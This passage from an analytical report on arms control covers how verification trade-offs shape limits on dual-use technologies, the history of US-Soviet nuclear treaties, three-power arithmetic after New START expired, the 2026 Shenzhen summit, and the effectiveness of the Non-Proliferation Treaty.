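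Technology was only part of that change. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by political shifts such as a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. British cabinet papers and a CIA study of 1951 do describe the trade-off explicitly, so the fear of inspection existed at the time.

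### Which technologies are hardest to check

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use does not explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. When it is low, a rival needs closer monitoring. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspector who comes to check one item sees many other secrets. Together the two measures produce four situations:

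| | Few uses, kept apart from other activities | Many uses, across armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell from civilian | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Modest prospects, with restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| Military use hard to tell from civilian | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970; by forecast, AI |

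Vaynman and Volpe tested the scheme on 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves. They drew the list from earlier studies, the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed talks. Some technologies changed position over time, so the list produced 29 cases. They graded each case on the two measures and examined whether states had reached an agreement and how they checked it. In 16 cases the technology was easy to distinguish but widely used, and in eight of those cases states agreed to limits without any cooperative monitoring. Almost every attempt at an agreement failed in the five cases in the dead zone.

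Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear work is kept separate from a country's other activities. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors can establish what it is doing. But they learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from civilian nuclear plants. They also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

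Biotechnology started in the same position and moved into the dead zone after the molecular biology revolution of the 1950s. Some lethal agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses, and many parts of the economy now use biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the dead zone, has no working verification system, and the Soviet Union cheated on it.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone too, though their data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not technologies that improve other weapons. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from outside, with any difference in the code. A government that let inspectors see its code might also expose many other military systems and commercial products. They advise regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although a rival could then respond only after the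 harm was done.

Lamberth and Scharre are less pessimistic about some uses of AI. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all such drones, whatever software they run, because their size and weapons are visible. States could also build the permitted software into hardware that nobody can rewrite, or install devices that report every change to the software. Such a device might cause a false alarm if a government made an innocent update on the eve of a war.

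The historical test has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe count the biological convention as support for their theory because its verification is so poor, but the theory predicted that states would not reach such an agreement at all. They also describe chemical and biological weapons in much the same way, as the work of specialised military units, with related civilian technology throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as isolated and put biotechnology in the dead zone. This difference happens to match the outcomes, since states did agree to inspections for chemical weapons.

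Anti-satellite weapons support the theory better. American and Soviet negotiators failed to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair it or wreck it, and Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of forbidden weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the inspections needed to try might expose secrets to an unacceptable degree. But Lamberth and Scharre count the same weapons as an example of successful tacit restraint. The dead zone therefore seems to prevent written, verified limits more than it prevents restraint.

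### What satellites can and cannot see

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The United States wanted extensive inspections of missile and space-launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the time of SALT I, the United States had stopped asking for inspections, and both sides relied on national technical means.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with removing the trade-off, because each side could count the other's missile silos without either government opening its bases. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the rockets mattered more. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. Later in the decade, missiles moved into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. By 1971, American analysts could easily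 tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, since satellite photographs can be used to verify a limit on missiles only if the missiles look different from everything else in them.

A satellite can photograph a biological laboratory, but the picture does not show which microbe the staff are growing inside or why. Sharper cameras would not help much, because even an inspector in the room might be unable to tell defensive research from the start of a weapons programme. An inspection could also expose legitimate secrets, such as an unpatented drug.

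### What past attempts have in common

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and they condensed their findings in the 2023 article. They sort the causes of success into two groups.

One group of factors affects whether states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, and they call a weapon horrible if it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately, or threatens the political order or stability in a crisis. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has lasted partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

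For a limit to work, states need a clear rule, the ability to obey it, a way to check others and a small enough number of necessary participants. Before the First World War, states had banned only projectiles that released poison gas, so Germany could claim to be within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler began the Blitz, and what was left of the restraint on bombing cities collapsed. Complete bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules that allow some uses. The complicated Soviet-American treaties are exceptions, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

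Much of this agrees with the bargaining theory. States gain little from cheating when a weapon has low military value, and being able to check each other lets them detect cheating in time. Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of retaliation keeps states to their agreements. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Several agreements lasted without formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. The theory allows for this when the weapon has little military value.

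These cases also improve on the theory, which requires victims to recognise deliberate cheating. The bombing of London shows how an accident can end an agreement that both sides would have preferred to keep, and the gas rule shows how vague wording lets a state deny cheating. Clear rules, and rules that armed forces are unlikely to break by accident, make both problems less likely.

The evidence on horribleness fits the theory less well. Chemical weapons have some military value, if only because they force an enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have given them up. Revulsion may explain part of this. But Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War and never against powers that could reply in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation explains much of it.

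Scharre and Lamberth leave the commitment problem off their list of obstacles. They note that states hesitate to give up a new weapon before they know its value, but they do not treat a rapid shift in power separately.

The objection that Downs and colleagues raised about compliance records also applies to the survey. Most of its successes involve weapons of limited military value, which are the easiest to renounce. It covers limits that states tried to set, so it is better evidence about which attempts last than about why most arms races continue without limits. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth rank the biological ban among the most successful agreements despite its violators, because most states have complied, while Vaynman and Volpe call it flawed because nobody can verify compliance.

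## Limits on nuclear arsenals, from the Baruch Plan to the Shenzhen summit

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for any theory of restraint because the great powers value them above all other weapons. Washington and Moscow failed completely in their first attempt to agree on limits, in 1946, but they limited their long-range nuclear forces for most of the years between 1972 and 2026.

### The Baruch Plan

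In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and its inspectors could search any country for hidden plants. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

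Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy every existing bomb within three months, then work out controls, and Moscow would keep its veto.

The order of inspection and disarmament determined which side bore the risk until both were complete. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still held the only bombs. Washington could then halt the process at any stage, having learned where Soviet factories and bases were. If disarmament came first, the United States would scrap its bombs and trust a closed state not to build any in secret. The American stockpile held only about nine bombs, so a handful of hidden Soviet bombs would have equalled it.

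Even if the plan had been carried out in full, the two sides would have been unequal, because American scientists already knew how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists would still have had to find out. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and a state that expects to catch up within a few years loses a good deal by agreeing to stop. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. Days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

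### Five agreements between two powers

By the time negotiators succeeded, both sides had large arsenals and neither had to disarm first.

| Agreement | What it capped | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen at about 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet | National technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile-defence interceptors: 100 at each of two sites, and from 1974 at one site only | National technical means |
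| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | Inspections of bases and a permanent watch on one factory in each country |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's own counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Twelve kinds of inspection and an exchange of data from missile tests |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Up to 18 inspections a year and an exchange of data every six months |

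The Soviet build-up of the 1960s removed the inequality that had wrecked the Baruch Plan. By 1972 each side could destroy the other and count its launchers by satellite. The Interim Agreement froze launcher numbers for five years, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The agreement left out bombers, in which the United States led, and multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). Congress still disliked the unequal launcher totals and passed a resolution from Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

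The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because they give the other side a reason to build more missiles. Suppose 50 of a state's warheads would survive an enemy's first strike. If the enemy has no defences, all 50 can hit back. If the enemy has 40 interceptors that never miss, only ten get through, and the state will want another 40 to survive. If only one warhead in ten survives a first strike, that means building 400 more. Governments that wanted to stop adding missiles therefore had to limit interceptors as well. They could check the limit by satellite because the radars that guided the interceptors were enormous and took years to build.

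The INF Treaty became possible mainly because Soviet policy changed. Gorbachev accepted inspectors, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that Washington first restrict its research on missile defence. He also agreed to destroy 1,846 Soviet missiles in return for the destruction of 846 American ones. A complete ban made compliance easier to check, since a single banned missile anywhere would prove a violation. For 13 years, each side kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants.

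START I took nine years to negotiate, including a long break after American missiles began arriving in Europe in 1983. It was the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range weapons. Negotiators assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the two sides could count warheads by counting missiles. The rules undercounted the weapons on bombers, so in practice each side could hold more than the limit of 6,000 warheads. By the time the treaty was signed, INF inspections had given both militaries three years' experience of hosting foreign officers on their bases.

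START I and its inspections ended in December 2009. The United States and Russia already planned to keep fewer weapons, but each still wanted to know what the other had. Under New START, they declared how many warheads each missile actually carried. An inspection team could then choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which stayed under covers to protect their design. Ten of the 18 annual visits were to bases with deployed weapons and eight were to other sites. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

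### Stability or competition?

The usual explanation for these agreements combines mutual vulnerability, rough parity and satellites. Parity mattered because equal forces gave negotiators an obvious place to set the limits.

Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), and John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), think this explanation overstates how content Washington was with the nuclear stalemate. In their view, American leaders in the 1970s doubted that the stalemate was permanent and wanted an advantage. Because Congress would not pay for a race in numbers, the administration used SALT to cap numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and kept competing in accuracy and other technology, where the United States was ahead.

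Green and Maurer explain the agreements better than the usual account does, and the best evidence is which weapons each agreement left unrestricted. The Interim Agreement froze launchers when Moscow was adding them and Washington was not, and it did not limit MIRVs. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, then told Congress that he could not support the agreements unless it also funded a new submarine and a new bomber. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missile in which the Soviet Union had more, but did not limit air- and sea-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States was strong.

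The ABM Treaty is harder to reconcile with the competitive view, because it restrained a technology in which the United States was probably ahead. A defender of that view could reply that the American missile defense system had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so Nixon gave up something that Congress might have cancelled anyway. New START is stronger evidence against the competitive view. When it took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and had to cut them to 700, while Russia had 521 and could have added some. Washington kept many spare warheads that it could load onto its remaining missiles, but a government intent on advantage is unlikely to have chosen that cap.

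The competitive account therefore best explains what the treaties of 1972 and 1987 covered, but it doesn't explain why limits were possible at all. As the usual explanation holds, they were possible only if each side could notice the other's cheating and survive it. But if Green and Maurer are even partly right, a government may leave a treaty that no longer helps it compete, even if its rival has complied.

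### How the limits came apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the country needed protection against terrorists and hostile states armed with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

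The United States later deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack, but Moscow worried that larger defences might follow. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a manoeuvrable gliding warhead, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and did not return to compliance after the United States detected the violation. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles the United States had given up.

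Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. The two sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, objecting that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. His objection is a direct example of the trade-off between transparency and security. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits. Satellites could still be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the cap. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the cap during 2024, but it could not be sure.

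In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits after the treaty expired, to allow time for talks. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in its *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that Trump failed to respond, but in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

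Missile defence has become a grievance again. Trump wants to build Golden Dome, a system to protect the whole United States. Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability* that Beijing and Moscow predicted in a joint statement that it would seriously harm international security. Kimball agrees that the new American interceptors would make it harder to reduce offensive weapons.

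China's arsenal also matters more to arms control than it once did. Kang puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article, estimates that China's arsenal has more than doubled in five years and grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. At that rate it would reach 1,000 around 2030, matching the Pentagon projection cited by Ozimek (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

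Kimball thinks China is building more warheads to ensure it can retaliate. The arithmetic behind the ABM Treaty makes this plausible. If one in ten of 600 Chinese warheads survived a first strike, 60 would be left, and 16 would get past 44 perfect interceptors. With 1,000 warheads, 56 would get through. Real interceptors often miss, so these figures overstate the danger to China from the present system, but Chinese planners have to consider the possibility of a much larger one. The build-up would also give China more freedom to threaten its neighbours, and other governments cannot tell from the silos which purpose matters more.

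### Why three powers are harder than two

Let U, R and C be the numbers of warheads that the United States, Russia and China may hold. Suppose Washington insists on matching its two rivals combined, while Moscow insists on parity with Washington:

U ≥ R + C

R ≥ U

Substituting the second condition into the first gives U ≥ U + C, which is true only if C is zero, so no treaty can meet both demands while China has any nuclear weapons.

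Without a treaty, the same demands lead to an arms race. If Russia has 1,550 warheads and China has 600, the United States wants 2,150 to match their combined total. Russia then wants 2,150 too, so the United States wants 2,750. Each round adds 600 warheads to both arsenals, even if China builds no more.

Washington does not have to demand as many weapons as Russia and China combined. A congressional commission argued in 2023 that American forces must be able to deter both countries at the same time, which is a looser requirement. Pressure to add weapons comes mostly from the American practice of targeting an enemy's nuclear forces. China has built about 320 silos in three new missile fields, and assigning two warheads to each would take 640, or about 41 per cent of the deployed warheads that New START allowed. Judging by Jackson's resolution of 1972, Congress might also object to a treaty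 that let the two rivals together hold twice as many weapons as the United States.

The United States could match the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined if Russia accepted fewer weapons than the United States. With an American cap of 1,550 and 600 Chinese warheads, Russia would be limited to 950. Once China reached 1,000, Russia's limit would fall to 550. Moscow has no evident reason to accept cuts to offset China's growth. According to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Russian officials have instead pushed to bring Britain and France into any multilateral talks. If Russia insisted on matching the American, British and French arsenals combined, both conditions could be met only if China, Britain and France had no warheads.

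### Ways round the problem

The United States could drop the demand to match both rivals. If it needs only to retaliate, then only the number of its own weapons that would survive an attack matters, and Chinese silos do not make American submarines at sea any easier to find. This is the usual theory of the nuclear stalemate, but if Green is right, American planners never fully accepted it.

ECFR discusses a voluntary promise by the United States, Russia and China to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably remain under 700 even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. Russia would keep its parity with the United States, and China could join without scrapping anything. The three countries can also count many of each other's launchers by satellite, though missiles on trucks are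 harder to find than silos.

But the ceiling does not limit warheads. A state with 700 single-warhead missiles could put three warheads on each, for a total of 2,100, without exceeding it. ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. It would also be shallow by the test of Downs and colleagues, at least for China. It might still be worth having, because Washington and Moscow would otherwise have no ceiling, and because a limit China had already accepted would be easier to tighten later.

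Kimball proposes a freeze by all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They would keep their forces at the present size and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That promise would close the gap in the launcher ceiling, but inspectors would need to look inside missiles to confirm it. The freeze would also hold China at roughly an eighth of the American or Russian total. Kimball also wants Washington and Moscow to return to their own talks on a successor to New START, which would not have to wait for China.

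China prefers a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first. No state would have to reveal or reduce its forces, which suits China because it has the smallest arsenal of the three. Inspectors could not verify the promise, since it concerns what leaders would do in a war. ECFR notes that critics call it unenforceable and possibly counterproductive.

The history of the ABM Treaty suggests another exchange, in which the United States would limit Golden Dome and China would limit its missiles. This would address the reason Kimball gives for China's buildup. Washington would have to give up a programme the president has personally championed, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

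### The Shenzhen summit

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about 80 minutes. Their declaration has four points, the last of which is about nuclear weapons. In the first three, they commit to reforming the United Nations, plan a larger supply of refined fuels, and object to the International Criminal Court abusing its jurisdiction over state officials. In the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the fourth point has two sentences. One repeats the 1985 formula that a nuclear war cannot be won. In the other, they promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Ozimek notes that the versions published by the three governments differ mainly in whose name comes first.

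The text gives no date for the dialogue and names nobody to conduct it. It contains no numbers and does not mention New START or missile defence. It also does not mention disarmament, although the same three countries, with Britain and France, had declared in January 2022 that their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons. The Korea Times reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

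After Trump met Xi on 24 September, the White House announced that he had called for three-way talks on nuclear reductions, but Kimball points out that the Chinese account of the meeting left this out. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes Trump telling Fox News on the morning of the summit that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". It also quotes him saying that the Chinese had offered to stop if the United States would cut 2,000 of its own, which he called hard for him to do.

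Beijing's official position is still that all nuclear weapons should eventually be eliminated. Xi repeated it in a statement released before the meeting, but left out the usual condition that Washington and Moscow must first make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association notes the omission, which may be a signal but is weak evidence of a new policy. If Trump's account is accurate, China was still asking for large American cuts that same week, and Kang reports the old condition as current. China does favour limits on the United States and Russia. TASS, the Russian state news agency, summarises a joint statement in which Beijing welcomed Russia's offer to keep observing New START's limits, which do not apply to China.

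Moscow lowered expectations within a day. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said on 20 November that the meeting might become a starting point, but that he saw no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, whether with the United States alone or in a group of three (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). He added that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Putin was warmer but no more specific. At a press conference, he spoke of mutual understanding, if not agreement, on several subjects and said that only God knows what will come next (transcript in Ivanov, *Владимир Путин*).

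Opinions of the summit depend partly on what it is compared with. Eurasia Review compares it with February, when New START had just expired and the three powers had no common channel, and counts the promise of dialogue as real progress. Kimball replies in effect that a channel already existed. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament, and American and Chinese officials had been meeting quietly on its margins during 2026. Kimball's argument is stronger. The three leaders' meeting and a nuclear pledge from the three alone were new, but each had already agreed to talk about nuclear risks.

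Neither Washington nor Moscow had begun follow-up negotiations by the time Kimball's December article appeared. Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, said after the summit that diplomats would continue the work but the three governments had not yet planned any joint consultations on nuclear risk, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков*. Eurasia Review suggested judging the December G20 meeting in Miami by whether the three powers named their negotiators.

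## Keeping nuclear weapons from other states

The Shenzhen declaration also promises talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow worked together on this before they could agree to limit their own arsenals. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, four years before SALT I.

This bargain was easier because neither superpower had to give up a weapon and both expected to gain. Each new nuclear state would be one more government able to start a nuclear war, and an ally with its own bomb would need its protector less. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China was already quarrelling openly with Moscow when it tested one in 1964. American planners still worried about proliferation after the Cold War. In a 1992 document quoted in American Affairs, they warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany and Japan to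 arm.

But stopping a determined state places a heavy burden on a superpower. It takes sanctions, aid or promises of protection, and punishing an ally may drive it towards the other superpower. Suppose keeping the number of nuclear states small benefits each superpower by 50 units, and stopping one determined state is a burden of 8 units. It is worthwhile for a superpower acting alone to stop up to six states. If the two share the burden equally, it is worthwhile to stop up to twelve. If 13 states are determined to have the bomb, the burden outweighs the benefit even with joint enforcement, so the arrangement works only if most states are willing to go without.

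States' willingness to forgo nuclear weapons depends partly on enforcement. A government may be content without a bomb until its neighbour starts building one. When the superpowers stop the few states determined to build one, they also reassure the others.

### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Tests above ground scatter radioactive debris that a rival can collect outside the country, so the partial ban needed no inspectors.

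The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty restrained newcomers more than the superpowers, which already had data from hundreds of tests and could afford to continue testing underground. They carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign. During the final negotiations, Kennedy had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

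A test ban cannot stop every determined state from developing nuclear weapons. India had signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground tests, and held its first test underground in 1974. South Africa built six bombs without a full test, because a simple uranium bomb is likely to work the first time.

### The bargain and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had done so.

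| Article | What the parties promise |
|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states will not hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members will not acquire or make them |
| III | Those members will accept international inspection of all their nuclear material |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and will share the technology |
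| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty places unequal obligations on its members. Inspectors can check whether a state without nuclear weapons is keeping its Article II promise not to acquire them, but Article VI sets no numerical targets or deadlines for disarmament by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

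The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the inspections, known as safeguards. Each state reports its stocks of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and use cameras and seals to watch it between visits. For each plant they calculate how much is unaccounted for:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. Measurement errors make this hard at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with an error of 1 per cent, could have 80 kg missing from its accounts without any theft. That is ten times the threshold, so inspectors cannot rely on the accounts alone.

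The accounts also cover only what a state declares, which is how Iraq hid part of its programme while a member. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. States choose whether to accept it.

### Controls on suppliers

India, which had never joined the NPT, made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test showed that exporters could unintentionally help a country build a nuclear weapon. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to require safeguards on what they sold and to be cautious about exporting plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

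Exporters needed a common rule because a country that refused a sale on its own would lose the business to a competitor. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up buying a plutonium plant from France in 1976, and France abandoned a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978. But Pakistan enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

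### Collusion or consent?

Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the superpowers colluded to force some states to comply with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They combine two older explanations of the treaty, as a grand bargain and as a cartel of the strong. In their account, most states gave up the bomb willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states. The cartel was needed to coerce the states that wanted the bomb regardless, and this was feasible because there were only a few of them. Coe and Vaynman support this with the history of the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

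The drafting of the treaty fits their account well. In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical texts. The two countries also shared intelligence. In August 1977, while they were backing opposite sides in southern Africa, the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellite images confirmed the finding, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place.

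Other scholars doubt that the spread of nuclear weapons was the main reason for the cooperation. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks it came mostly from the new balance between the superpowers. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Washington had to reduce the risk of war in Europe. He also argues that the Soviet Union worried more about a West German bomb than about China. The negotiations support him on Germany, since Moscow agreed to a treaty only after Washington dropped its plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germans.

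Superpowers also relaxed enforcement when they needed an ally. The United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said it would set the matter aside "for the time being".

The rival account is that most of the credit belongs to the states that chose not to build nuclear weapons. Ireland, rather than a superpower, began the campaign at the United Nations for a nonproliferation treaty in 1958. Many governments had no enemy that a bomb would deter, and others had an ally to protect them. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* notes that security guarantees reassured states that would otherwise have felt threatened by giving up the option of building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry largely by themselves. In 1991, they set up a joint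 agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, years before either joined the NPT.

Coe and Vaynman also accept that most states complied willingly, but the two accounts differ on how many would have kept complying if nobody had stopped the rest. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all had the industry to build a bomb and reason to want one, and American pressure and protection both held them back. Consent explains most of the treaty's membership, but enforcement probably mattered more for states whose weapons could have led others to build their own.

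### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

In March 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. Nedal writes in *Risks From Great-Power Competition* that experts of the 1950s and 1960s expected 20 or 30. There are now nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The lower number doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because the forecasters tended to count countries able to build a bomb, and many of those never tried.

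According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and only North Korea has left the treaty. But Downs and colleagues' objection to compliance records applies here too, because states that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out.

A raw comparison of treaty members with non-members can be misleading. Suppose 20 states out of 100 want a bomb, and each of the 20 has a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. The other 80 never start one. All 80 join, along with ten of the 20. The 90 members then start one programme a year on average, a rate of 1.1 per cent. The ten non-members also start one a year on average, a rate of 10 per cent. The treaty seems to cut the risk ninefold, although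 it has had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared pairs of similar cases, one inside the treaty and one outside. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that they found a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. If those chances stayed constant for a decade, about half the non-members would pursue a weapon, compared with 11 per cent of members.

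Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the best statistical evidence available. It is stronger than the 13 earlier studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. It is still not conclusive, because governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide their intentions, so two states that look alike in the data may have had quite different aims. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be large to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably did reduce proliferation, though perhaps by less than they estimated.

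*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* cites critics who argue that one part of the bargain, sharing civilian nuclear technology, led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

### The arrangement in 2026

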